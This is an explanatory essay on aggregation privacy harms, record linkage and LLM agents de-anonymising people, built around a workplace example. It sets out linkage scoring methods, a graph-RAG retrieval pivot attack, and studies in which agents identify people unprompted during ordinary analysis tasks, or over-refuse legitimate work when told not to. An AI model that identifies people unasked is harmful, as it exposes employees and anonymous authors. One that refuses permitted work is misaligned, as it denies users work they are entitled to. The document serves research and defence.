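In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Solove (2006) calls the gathering of information about a person aggregation. A single piece of information reveals little, but the pieces together begin to form a portrait of the person. Aggregation is one of sixteen privacy problems in the taxonomy, and Solove uses it to argue against what he calls the secrecy paradigm, the assumption that information stops being private once it has been exposed in any way.

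Listing aggregation as a problem doesn't make every instance of it wrong. In *Against Privacy Essentialism* (2026), Solove treats surveillance, another item in the taxonomy, as having both benefits and problems, which he wants policy to weigh. Under the same approach to aggregation, somebody would have to weigh the benefits and problems of the join in Dana's case, whereas the manager's argument would skip that step.

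María Angel and Ryan Calo, whose criticism Solove was answering, argue that the taxonomy has no clear boundary and that a sceptical court may devalue a harm by classing it as a privacy harm when another value is at stake. They are partly right about Dana's case. If the manager denies Dana a promotion because of a suspected illness, discrimination describes the wrong more precisely. But Dana would still have a complaint if the manager worked out the treatment schedule and then treated Dana fairly.

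Courts may not recognise that complaint. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting agency had falsely labelled people as potential terrorists, and the Supreme Court denied standing to those whose reports had not gone to anyone else. Solove argues that the Court overlooked other harms, such as the effect of false records and the distress of being labelled this way. A court could easily overlook the manager's false belief about Dana's health in the same way if the manager never mentions it.

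#### The mosaic theory

Intelligence agencies have a version of this idea called the mosaic theory, in which items of little or no use on their own can become significant when combined (Pozen, 2005, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*). US agencies have relied on it to refuse freedom-of-information requests, arguing that a harmless-looking document might complete an adversary's picture. They use the theory to protect government secrets rather than personal privacy.

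Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, finds it uncontroversial that records can reveal more together than they do separately, but notes that people usually offer this mosaic theory as an argument for withholding records. That argument is hard to limit, because almost any record might reveal something when combined with another. Pozen considers the theory essentially valid but objects that agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable and overbroad ways. An employer would make the same mistake if it withheld every record that might reveal something in combination, and its managers would have almost nothing to read.

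The theory later moved into the law on police searches, where it does protect individuals. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. According to *A Shattered Looking Glass*, five Justices sympathised with the view that people can reasonably expect privacy in a quantity of information even if they can't expect it in the parts. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned location records held by mobile phone companies, the Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the record of their movements, because it reveals their family, political, professional, religious and sexual associations. The Court also observed that society had expected the police not to catalogue a person's every movement over a long period, and that the police mostly could not have done so. This observation is close to Bargury's point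 about friction.

*Carpenter* still does not give Dana a remedy. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, and it generally lets the police proceed once they have a warrant. The location cases also involved a great deal of one kind of data, while the inference about Dana rests on a handful of entries of different kinds, including three parking receipts. *Social Networks, Government Surveillance, and the Fourth Amendment Mosaic Theory* (2014) reports that even within Fourth Amendment law, scholars have widely called the mosaic theory untenable and too costly, and that it puts established police methods at risk, including informants and short-term surveillance by officers.

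These authorities show that permission to read several records does not always include permission to combine them, but none of them supports a rule that combining records always requires separate permission.

### The case for cleaning up permissions

Others accept that agents reveal things they shouldn't but blame careless permissions. The TikTok sketch in John's article gives an example. Brenda, a fictional employee, asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals, and it uses a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" to tell her that her job ends in February. Copilot uses delegated access, so the employee must already have permission to open such a file. Microsoft lists oversharing among the most common risks in adopting Copilot and publishes a plan for fixing it.

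Restricting access to the file has much to recommend it. Brenda should never have been able to open it, and she could have found it without an agent. This protects the company against both curious employees and agents, and an administrator can check the result afterwards. Nobody has to teach a model what is appropriate. Bargury's description of agents as finding and exploiting "misconfigurations and over-permissioning" also fits this position.

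Cleaning up permissions removes access that nobody would defend, such as sites shared with the whole company, forgotten public links, and group memberships that no one has reviewed for years. In Dana's case it would probably remove the manager's access to the badge log. But the manager would still need the calendar to arrange cover and the parking receipts to approve claims, and the leave dates and receipts would still point to a hospital. The manager would also still see the survey comments, because managers are given the survey so that they can read them. Even after a perfect clean-up, the agent could still identify Dana as the author of the complaint.

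Finer permissions help once somebody has spotted a particular combination of records. Finance might approve parking claims itself, for example, or hide the address of the car park. But spotting the combination is difficult, because an administrator who reviews each store separately will see nothing wrong with any of them. There can also be too many combinations to review. Counting every set of two or more, four stores can be combined in eleven ways and twenty stores in 1,048,555.

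### Harm from lawful steps

KC and colleagues built their definition of compositional privacy harm around that kind of failure. In their everyday example, a person tells a friend something in confidence, the friend mentions it in passing at a dinner, and a guest later repeats it to the person's employer. The confidence reaches the employer even though each conversation may be unremarkable.

The three conditions are that each step is lawful, each step is necessary, and the outcome breaks either the norms of the original setting or a legal rule that protects the information, with a real effect on the person. KC and colleagues contrast this with cumulative risk, where each step adds a weakness that a reviewer could see and correct.

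Their main example concerns X, a cancer survivor who is entitled under national law not to declare a past diagnosis to an insurer. X tells a chatbot about fearing that the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature stores this. Later X asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire, and it drafts answers that never mention cancer but do refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits them, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates X as a higher risk. Information passed between the two companies only through X. If X contests the decision, the rating can be traced to answers that X submitted.

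It is doubtful that every step here is lawful. The chatbot's operator may have violated purpose limitation by reusing the conversation, and the insurer may have broken the law that protects survivors if that law also covers indirect signs of a diagnosis. KC and colleagues answer both objections by saying that, either way, nobody who looked at a single step would see the problem. This is reasonable, but it implicitly weakens the first condition from "each step is lawful" to "each step looks lawful on its own". The weaker condition is arguably more useful to employers, because their reviewers also see one step at a time.

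The definition might also be too broad. Suppose a pupil tells a teacher in confidence about being beaten at home. The teacher tells the school nurse, the nurse tells a social worker, and the social worker moves the pupil somewhere safe. Each step is lawful and necessary, the information has left the setting in which the pupil shared it, and the effect on the pupil is real. To avoid counting the rescue as a privacy harm, we have to say that "a real effect" means a bad one, or that a teacher's promise of confidence never covered danger to the child. Both are plausible, but both rely entirely on the third condition to distinguish a harm from a rescue. Lawfulness and necessity only explain why nobody noticed the harm in time.

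The definition also does not identify who did wrong. X asked for help, the chatbot gave it, and the insurer assessed the form it received. KC and colleagues propose that responsibility should follow each actor's part in making the information usable in a new setting. In the insurance case, responsibility would fall mainly on the chatbot's operator, because the hints about X's health would not have appeared if the chatbot had been limited to notes from similar situations.

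### Joins that somebody ought to make

Failing to join records can also do harm. Victoria Climbié was eight when her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner killed her in London in 2000. Lord Laming's public inquiry reported in 2003 that social services, police and hospitals had all come into contact with her and had missed at least twelve chances to intervene. Different agencies held different parts of her history. In the United States, the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the CIA had known since early 2000 that one future hijacker held a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. Officials did not put the two men on a watchlist until August 2001. The Commission found that confusion about the rules on sharing intelligence had contributed to the failure. Brookings remarks that people worry about having both too much privacy and too little, most of all in debates about counter-terrorism.

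These inquiries are strong evidence that joining records can matter, but weaker evidence for joining all of them. On some of Laming's twelve occasions, staff needed to make better use of information they already had. Inquiries also start from a disaster and trace the records that pointed to it, so they don't count similar records in cases where no disaster followed. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 10 million children are in grave danger, and that joining all their records flags 90% of those children and 1% of the rest. The join would find 900 children in danger and wrongly flag about 100,000 others.

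One test of whether someone has a duty to join records is whether anyone would have grounds to complain if they didn't. Victoria Climbié had such grounds, as did the passengers on the hijacked planes, because officials in both cases already had reason for concern about particular people and had the duty and power to act on what they learned. Nobody would have grounds to complain that Dana's manager had failed to work out a treatment schedule, because the manager had no concern that the join would resolve and could arrange cover without it.

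The British government's response to the Climbié case shows how quickly a duty to join records about a child in danger can become a reason to index millions of children about whom nobody is worried. The government built ContactPoint, a directory of every child in England and the professionals working with them. A new government closed the directory in 2010 as disproportionate.

The same two stores can support both kinds of join. If the office catches fire, somebody should compare the badge log with the leave calendar to find out whether Dana is still inside. The manager also has a good reason to compare expense claims with the calendar, since a claim for a day off may be a mistake or fraud. That comparison uses the same entries that point to the hospital, so an employer can't solve the problem by listing which stores its agent may combine. The fraud check only has to tell the manager whether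 any claim falls on a day of leave, and none of Dana's do.

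## How records about one person are matched

Comparing expense claims with the leave calendar is easy when both use the same staff number, but many workplace records have no such key. A receipt may carry only an initial and a surname, a referral letter may give a birth year and a site, and a survey response has no name. Joining records like these first requires deciding whether they concern the same person. Computer scientists call this entity resolution, and statisticians usually call it record linkage.

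Matching software first standardises the fields, so that "O'Neill, D." and "D ONEILL" become the same and every date has one format. It then limits which records it compares, because comparing every possible pair is impractical for large files. Two files of 100,000 records each make 10 billion pairs. The usual solution is blocking, in which the software compares only records that share a value, such as a birth year. If a clerk mistypes someone's birth year in one file, that person's two records end up in different blocks and the software doesn't compare them.

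For each remaining pair, the software compares the fields one by one and notes results such as "surname agrees" or "site missing on one record". It turns those results into a score, which it uses to decide whether the records match.

### The Fellegi–Sunter model

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) sets out the standard theory of how to score pairs of records and decide whether they match. The model uses two probabilities for each field. The *m* probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house, change their names and make typing errors. The *u* probability is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's Splink linkage software, describes *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure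 of coincidence. For example, *u* is about 1 in 2 for sex but only about 1 in 10,000 for date of birth.

A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the total weight, and one that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. A missing field adds nothing. Each extra unit of weight doubles the odds that the records match.

Suppose an agent finds an occupational health referral that gives a surname, a birth year and a site but no staff number. It compares the referral with one entry in a directory of 10,000 employees, and all three fields agree.

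| Field | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 6.57 |
| Birth year agrees | 0.98 | 0.0125 | 78.4 | 6.29 |
| Site agrees | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 2.17 |
| All three | | | 33,516 | 15.03 |

A weight of 15 gives a probability of about 77% that this employee is the person in the referral. Before the comparison, the odds were about 1 in 10,000. The evidence multiplies them by about 33,500, which gives odds of 3.35 to 1, or a probability of 3.35/4.35. The match remains uncertain because the directory is large. Among the other 9,999 employees, about 0.25 would be expected to agree on all three fields by chance. If the birth years had disagreed, that field would have contributed −5.6 to the weight instead of +6.3, and the probability would have been below one in a thousand.

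Fellegi and Sunter's rule has two thresholds. The software links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and marks the pairs in between as possible links for a person to check. The thresholds follow from how many false links and how many missed links the organisation will tolerate. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided. An employer that links only above 99% would send the referral to somebody who could look up the staff number.

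An organisation that tolerates enough error can do without the middle category. An agent that writes "occupational health saw Dana in March" also skips that category, but nobody has chosen the error rate. If the agent reports a hundred matches as facts when it is 77% sure of each, about 23 will be about the wrong person, and the reader cannot tell which. Conclusions that depend on these matches are even less certain. If the agent is 80% sure what condition a referral describes and 77% sure whose referral it is, it can be only about 62% sure that this employee has the condition.

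Even the 77% relies on the fields being independent once we know whether the pair matches, because adding the weights is valid only then. Two different people who share a surname, for example, must be no more likely to share a site than any other two people. This is often untrue in workplaces, because relatives join the same factory and some surnames are common in one town and rare in the next. If half of the pairs of different people who share a surname and birth year also share a site, then *u* for the site is 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the probability drops to 57%.

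However, agreement on a value counts for more the rarer the value is, as Fellegi and Sunter found when they calculated weights for individual surnames. If only one person in 5,000 has the surname on the referral, the same three agreements give a match probability above 99%.

### Details that single a person out

None of the three fields in the referral identifies anyone alone, but birth year and site are quasi-identifiers, details that can single a person out in combination. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney gave the best-known demonstration of this in the 1990s. A Massachusetts agency had released state employees' hospital records without names. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars and used postcode, birth date and sex to find the records of the state's governor, William Weld. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men,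 and Weld was the only one of the three in his postcode. Sweeney later estimated that these three details were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

Sweeney's remedy, published in 2002, was k-anonymity. A table has this property if every record shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least *k* − 1 others. The publisher achieves this by making details coarser, such as by giving an age band instead of a birth year, or by leaving some out. The staff engagement office did something similar when it labelled survey responses with a band for length of service. Two senior analysts on the manager's team have five to ten years' service, so *k* is 2 within the team.

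That protection is limited even when it works. If both senior analysts had accused the manager of favouritism, the manager could attribute the accusation to Dana without knowing which response was Dana's. The larger weakness is that the publisher must know in advance which details a reader could match on. The engagement office treated job title and length of service as quasi-identifiers and the comments as opinions. But anyone who also has the leave calendar can use the remark about missed Tuesday meetings as a quasi-identifier, which reduces *k* to 1 for that reader.

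Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov abandoned the distinction between quasi-identifiers and other data. Their 2008 paper, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, treats anything known about a person as a possible clue and allows some of the clues to be wrong. The algorithm gives each candidate record a score:

score = sum over the clues of (1 / log *n*) × similarity

Here *n* is the number of people in the data to whom the clue applies, so a rare clue counts for more. The algorithm then returns a match only if the gap between the best and second-best scores is large compared with the spread of all the scores. Otherwise it returns nothing. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried it on film ratings from about 500,000 Netflix subscribers, data that researchers have since given to AI agents. Eight ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers,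 even though two of the ratings could be wrong.

The same scoring links Dana to the survey. Suppose Dana's department has 400 people, of whom 60 are senior analysts, 150 have five to ten years' service and 5 were regularly away on Tuesdays. With natural logarithms, the three clues are worth 0.24, 0.20 and 0.62, so being away on Tuesdays counts for more than the other two together. Dana fits all three and scores 1.07. The team's other senior analyst fits the first two and scores 0.44. If three more teammates fit only the length of service and the remaining four fit none of the clues, Dana leads the second-highest scorer by about 1.9 standard deviations of the nine scores. Whether that counts as a match depends on the chosen threshold.

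The calculation also assumes that people who miss a meeting are on leave. It identifies the right person here, but the other senior analyst could have been in the building every Tuesday and skipped the meeting, and the calendar would not have shown that.

### What language models change

Sweeney's matching method required both files to share columns, and Narayanan and Shmatikov's required both to record the same kind of behaviour. A language model can compare a sentence about someone missing planning meetings with four rows of leave dates, even though they share no field and no programmer foresaw the comparison. It can also link a nickname in a chat message, a job title in an email signature and a partial address on a receipt to one employee.

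An agent can also search for evidence, as a human investigator would. After reading the survey comment, it can guess that the author was on leave, look for analysts who were away on Tuesdays, find Dana, and open the expense claims to see what Dana was doing.

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) examines retrieval systems that pick an entity first and then retrieve whatever is connected to it. Once such a system has picked an entity, right or wrong, it tends to retrieve the same material on repeated attempts. A user who asks a question five times and gets the same name each time has therefore learned very little about whether the name is right.

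Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, found that language models match records less strictly as a profile grows. They showed models a set of verified records of one French company, then a new record, and asked whether it belonged to the same company. They kept the new record the same while increasing the number of verified records from one to sixteen. In six open-weight models, the rate of accepting a record from a different company with a similar name rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. In Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 0.5% to 24.5%. The models also recognised many more true matches, but they had mostly become more likely to accept any record, and only slightly better at telling true matches from false ones.

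Having one wrong record in the set also made a model more likely to accept another. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record of the wrong company, Qwen2.5-32B accepted a second record of that wrong company 55% of the time, up from 31%. Standards did not loosen in the Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with a full address was enough to identify the company. Han and colleagues tested companies, not people, but parking receipts and door times are closer to the French case because each is weak evidence of identity. An agent that has already gathered a dozen items about Dana may therefore accept a thirteenth about somebody else on little evidence.

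### How accurate the matching is

The largest recent test does include people. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and lists of politicians, most of them judged by professional analysts. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of declared matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. The best language model, GPT-4o, reached 99.0%, and an open model small enough to run on an organisation's own machines reached 98.2%. The rule-based system that OpenSanctions had been using reached 91.3%.

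These scores make every system look better than it is. A third of the pairs are matches that follow automatically from other matches, and 77% of pairs in the whole collection match, so a program that always answered yes would score 87.0%. Errors on pairs that do not match are more informative for privacy. In Smith and colleagues' breakdown, the rules wrongly declared a match for about 62% of those pairs, because OpenSanctions preferred sending doubtful cases to an analyst to missing a match. GPT-4o wrongly declared a match for about 4%.

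Four per cent is low for pairs chosen because they look alike, but an agent searching an organisation's records meets far more non-matching pairs than matching ones. Smith and colleagues' standard prompt also instructed the models not to treat missing information as evidence of a difference, and to declare a match unless they found a conflict. That default is sensible when three in four pairs match, but it would work badly in a directory of 10,000 people, because two sparse records rarely conflict. The Fellegi–Sunter model also gives missing fields no weight, but it starts from odds of 1 in 10,000 and requires enough evidence from the other fields to overcome them.

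Language models do not always match records better than simple methods. On 2,194 pairs of product listings, *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) compared a language model with a rule that matched listings if they had enough words in common. The rule scored 0.950 and the model 0.948. Adding examples and guidance about product codes to the prompt reduced the model's score to 0.914. Product listings usually share distinctive words, but Dana's survey comment and leave dates share almost none, so a word-counting rule could not have connected them.

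### Indexes that match in advance

Organisations often match records before anyone searches them. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes a system that compares names, birth dates, addresses and other details across prison, probation and court records. The system treats any two records whose probability of matching is above a set threshold as belonging to one person, and gives that person a linked identifier. Staff who later look someone up see the matches the software has already made.

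Some retrieval agents rely on a similar structure called a knowledge graph. Software reads the documents in advance, creates a node for each person, company and project they mention, and links each passage to the nodes for those it mentions. To answer a question, the agent finds passages with a similar meaning, as in ordinary retrieval, then follows their links through the nodes to other passages. If a leave entry and a hospital receipt both link to a node for Dana, an agent that finds one can also retrieve the other, even if the two texts have nothing else in common.

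Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how this second stage, graph expansion, affects access control. In the test, an engineering user with limited clearance queried 1,000 synthetic documents divided among engineering, finance, human resources and security. Similarity search alone never returned anything the user was not allowed to see, because the document store checked permissions first. With graph expansion added, 334 of 350 ordinary questions brought forbidden material into the model's context window, on average 16 items out of about 110. Thornton also tested attacks, but these 350 questions involved no planted documents and no attempt to reach other departments' data.

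The leak occurred because the shared nodes had no permission labels. Several departments might mention the same supplier or employee, but the node belonged to none of them, and the software did not check permissions again after passing through it. Every leak was exactly two steps from a permitted passage, one to the shared node and one out. Shared employees were the most common named bridge, appearing in 104 of the 334 leaking queries. In 175 of the 334, Thornton found no meaningful bridge. The software had made nodes out of dates, sums of money and generic terms, and had connected departments that merely mentioned the same ones.

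Real documents leaked too, at rates that depended on how much the departments had in common. Thornton sorted 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron into five departments, and 139 of 200 queries leaked. Only 17 of 200 queries leaked in formal company filings sorted by industry. Checking permissions again on everything the graph returned stopped the leaks in all three collections and added less than a millisecond.

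That fix would not help Dana. Thornton counted items that the user had no permission to read, but Dana's manager is allowed to read all four stores. A permission check would therefore pass every item connected to Dana's node. The agent would receive the leave dates, receipts and door times together and would not have to guess that they were about the same person.

A graph can also reveal a connection without quoting any document. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built graphs from Enron emails and from conversations between doctors and patients, then tried to extract their contents. The graph systems leaked less of the original text than ordinary retrieval did, but more of the entities and relationships. For a manager, a stored link between Dana and a hospital department would be as revealing as the appointment letter. The prompts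 were deliberate attacks that asked for everything the system had retrieved, so the results do not show how often an ordinary request would expose such a link. The results do cast doubt on summarising retrieved material as a safeguard. Summaries reduced leakage when the attacker had no particular person in mind, but could increase it when the attacker asked about someone specific, because a good summary keeps the important details.

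### When the match is wrong

*TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court case about people falsely labelled as potential terrorists, arose from a crude method of matching records. TransUnion sold businesses an alert that compared only a customer's first and last name with the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged his name as a match, so his wife bought the car in her own name.

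The error is clear under the Fellegi–Sunter model. Hardly any car buyers are on the Treasury's list, so the prior odds of a match are tiny, and agreement on a common name cannot overcome them. Comparing birth dates would have helped, because a disagreement counts heavily against a match. Ramirez represented a class of 8,185 people, and TransUnion had sent reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses.

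Even better software can mistake two people for one. Smith and colleagues describe two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who share a name. A rule-based system gave the pair a match score of 0.98, although their identity numbers and fathers' names differ. A language model that reads every field and looks for conflicts has a good chance of catching this mistake if the records contain such fields, but workplace records often don't.

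A false match at work can harm two people. Suppose another employee with Dana's name, at a different site, is being treated for depression, and an agent attaches that employee's referral to Dana. Dana's manager now wrongly believes that Dana is being treated for depression, and the other employee's diagnosis has reached a manager who should not have seen it. If the employer keeps a knowledge graph, software that merges people by name would put both employees in a single node. Anyone who later asked about either of them would get a mixture of both people's records, and neither employee would know there was an error to correct.

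More accurate matching would prevent this, but it would not protect Dana in the original case, where the harm comes from correct matches. It also exposes more personal information, because an agent settling a doubtful match usually has to read further details, such as a full birth date or a home address, about everyone it might be confusing with Dana.

Ahmed recommends that an agent ask the user when several records fit a name, instead of picking one. In the same small synthetic test that counted policy violations, the version with this and other checks gave no confidently wrong answers, while the version without them gave eight. Ahmed adds that the system should apply the user's permissions before it shows the candidates, since the list itself can disclose information. Asking works well when an order query could refer to either of two customers with similar names. But if an agent asked Dana's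 manager which of two senior analysts had written the complaint, the question would disclose too much by narrowing the author to two people.

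## Experiments in which agents identify people

Researchers who test matching software usually tell it to decide whether two records belong together, but a manager who asks an agent for a staffing plan gives no such instruction. Experiments on agents can therefore measure either requested identification, where the user asks who somebody is, or unrequested identification, where the agent works it out while doing another task. An agent can refuse a request to identify somebody, but it has no reason to refuse a request for a staffing plan, which doesn't ask it to identify anyone.

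### Film ratings and search histories

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) first tested requested identification, using the Netflix ratings that Narayanan and Shmatikov had studied. The researchers drew 1,000 subscribers at random and repeated the draw twice. The agent received all 1,000 anonymous histories and a fragment of one subscriber's history, containing two to eight ratings. The researchers had shifted about half the ratings by a star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The agent could write and run code but could not search the web. The table gives the share of subscribers that each method found.

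| Ratings in the fragment | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

GPT-5 had a large advantage only with two ratings, where it broke ties using weak clues such as how close the dates were. Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved, and its results varied widely between the three draws. With four or more ratings, the classical method was nearly as good as either agent.

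The agents reduced the labour of identifying people more than they improved accuracy. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design an algorithm, while Ko and colleagues only had to describe the task in ordinary language. However, Narayanan and Shmatikov's algorithm has been public since 2008, so an agent that can write code may have rebuilt it.

The second test used search histories that AOL released in 2006 under numbers instead of names. Ko and colleagues excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names, then selected 40 in which people had repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers corroborated ten of them from public evidence. The 40 histories were chosen for their promising clues, so the one-in-four rate can't be generalised to search histories as a whole. There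 is also no list of the real searchers against which to check the proposed identities.

### Matching accounts at scale

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to identify many more people. In their first setting, an agent with web access read a description of an anonymous account and tried to name its owner. The accounts belonged to 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the right answers were known. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, and this group of experiments cost under $2,000.

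In the other two settings, Lermen and colleagues used fixed collections of profiles so they could vary the difficulty. In one, they started from a known person and looked for that person's anonymous account. In the other, they looked for two anonymous accounts with the same owner. Their pipeline has four stages. A language model summarises what each account reveals, a similarity search produces a shortlist, a model compares the shortlisted candidates, and a final stage estimates how likely the best match is to be right, so the operator can discard doubtful matches.

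Lermen and colleagues report recall at a fixed precision. Recall is the share of findable people whom the system finds, and precision is the share of its answers that are correct.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Classical method at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match one person's comments in different film communities on Reddit | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
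| Match one person's Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The film task was hard because about half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of those users, compared with 48.1% of users who had mentioned ten or more films.

People who link an anonymous account to their LinkedIn profile probably hide less than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for this reason. The second Reddit task avoids that bias by splitting one person's account in two, but two halves of one account are likely to resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles their anonymous one.

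### Newer models

Both studies used models released in 2025. Several researchers have since tried to identify participants in interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which 1,250 professionals discussed their use of AI. Anthropic had removed names and other direct identifiers. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to particular publications, which in some cases identified the interviewee. Ko and colleagues also reported six identifications. Lermen and colleagues reported nine identifications among 33 scientists, as well as two matches that the transcripts contradicted. None of these researchers had a list of the real interviewees, so the reported identifications are uncertain.

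In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) solved that problem by writing 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people. They asked 15 combinations of model and settings to identify the interviewees. The best five correctly identified 47% to 48% of them. Two of the five used models that anyone can download, so a vendor's safeguards would not necessarily apply to them. The agents had more trouble retrieving the right name than recognising it. When the name appeared anywhere in the search results, they identified the person 91% of the time, but even the best agent retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews.

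The newest models can sometimes name an author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no list of candidates. It named the writers of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews that the organisers of a 2020 machine-learning conference had never published. Across all their authorship tests, fewer than 2% of documents led to a refusal.

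Success depended on how familiar the writer was to the model. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and for none by people it rated as unknown. Most employees have published little, which gives them some protection from this method. But an employer's agent could retrieve an employee's emails and reports and compare them with an anonymous comment. Desai and colleagues gave the models no writing samples, so their results do not show how well such a comparison would work.

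Paraphrasing made writers somewhat harder to identify. When Desai and colleagues had one model paraphrase a separate set of private reviews, accuracy on two other tests of authorship fell from about 41% to about 15%. A survey office could paraphrase comments before managers read them. That would disguise Dana's style, but any faithful paraphrase would still mention the missed Tuesday meetings.

Agents are also cheaper than human investigators. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study by researchers at ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR in which an agent matched a private investigator's findings for $16, compared with nearly $300 for the investigator. The researchers also had agents compile much longer profiles of about 140 consenting volunteers, at about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read their whole profile rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and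 27% of them thought it could seriously harm them or people close to them.

### Identification that nobody requested

Ko and colleagues built the InferLink benchmark to find out whether agents also identify people during ordinary work. Each test contains two tables of ten records each, one with identified records and one with anonymous records, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables have no staff number or email address in common, but they share five details about each person. Three are broad, such as a product category, and two are rare enough to single somebody out.

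The shared details come in three kinds:

- personal traits and habits, such as how often a customer asks for refunds
- times and places, such as when someone entered a restricted area
- a mixture of both

Ko and colleagues made 20 pairs of tables for each kind and used every pair with three requests. The first was an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. The second asked the agent to find any customer who appeared in both tables. The third gave a customer's number and asked for that customer's anonymous record. In Dana's office, the equivalent questions would be whether staff who miss meetings are less satisfied, whether any survey author appears in the leave calendar, and which survey response is Dana's.

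Every scenario also had to give the analyst a specific reason for having access to both tables, so the reads were authorised, as they were for Dana's manager.

When asked the ordinary business question, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. Picking one row from each table at random would succeed 1% of the time. None of the agents refused the question, which contained nothing objectionable.

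When asked to find anyone who appeared in both tables, GPT-5 succeeded in 85% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 92%. GPT-5's low rate of identifying people without being asked therefore did not come from a lack of ability. The two models were similarly able to identify people but differed greatly in how often they did so unasked, so an employer can't judge the risk of unrequested identification from how capable a model is.

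The identification may not have been entirely unrequested. Ko and colleagues required every business question to depend on both tables, and the obvious way to learn whether reviewers spend more, for example, is to match reviewers with customers. They also say the scripted conversation "elicits an identity hypothesis", and they counted a success if the agent identified the person at any point. An agent asked for a staffing plan, which needs only the leave calendar, would have much less reason to match anyone.

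Most of the matching was unnecessary. When Ko and colleagues repeated the tests with an instruction not to identify anyone, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in only 7% of cases with the ordinary question, while its average score for completing the task fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. That score measures whether the agent finished the task, not how good the answer was, so an agent could have given a vaguer answer without lowering its score.

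### Telling an agent not to identify anyone

The instruction told the agent not to use shared details to match anonymous records with named ones. If a user asked it to identify someone, it was supposed to refuse and offer statistics about the group instead. The table shows the results without and with the instruction.

| Request | Model | Shared person identified | Task score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
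| Ordinary question | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Ordinary question | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Ordinary question | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find anyone in both tables | o4-mini | 48% → 7% | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| Find anyone in both tables | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| Find anyone in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Find a particular person | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
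| Find a particular person | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Find a particular person | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

The instruction worked well against both kinds of identification. The largest drop in task score came when the user named a target, and Claude 4.5 lost more than half its score. Ko and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, in which the agent also refused legitimate work with the two tables.

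The instruction correctly described the data in Ko and colleagues' test, where the agent would find one dataset with real identities and another that was anonymous. An employer's instruction would lack this advantage, so an agent searching a whole workplace would first have to recognise which of its many results were supposed to stay anonymous.

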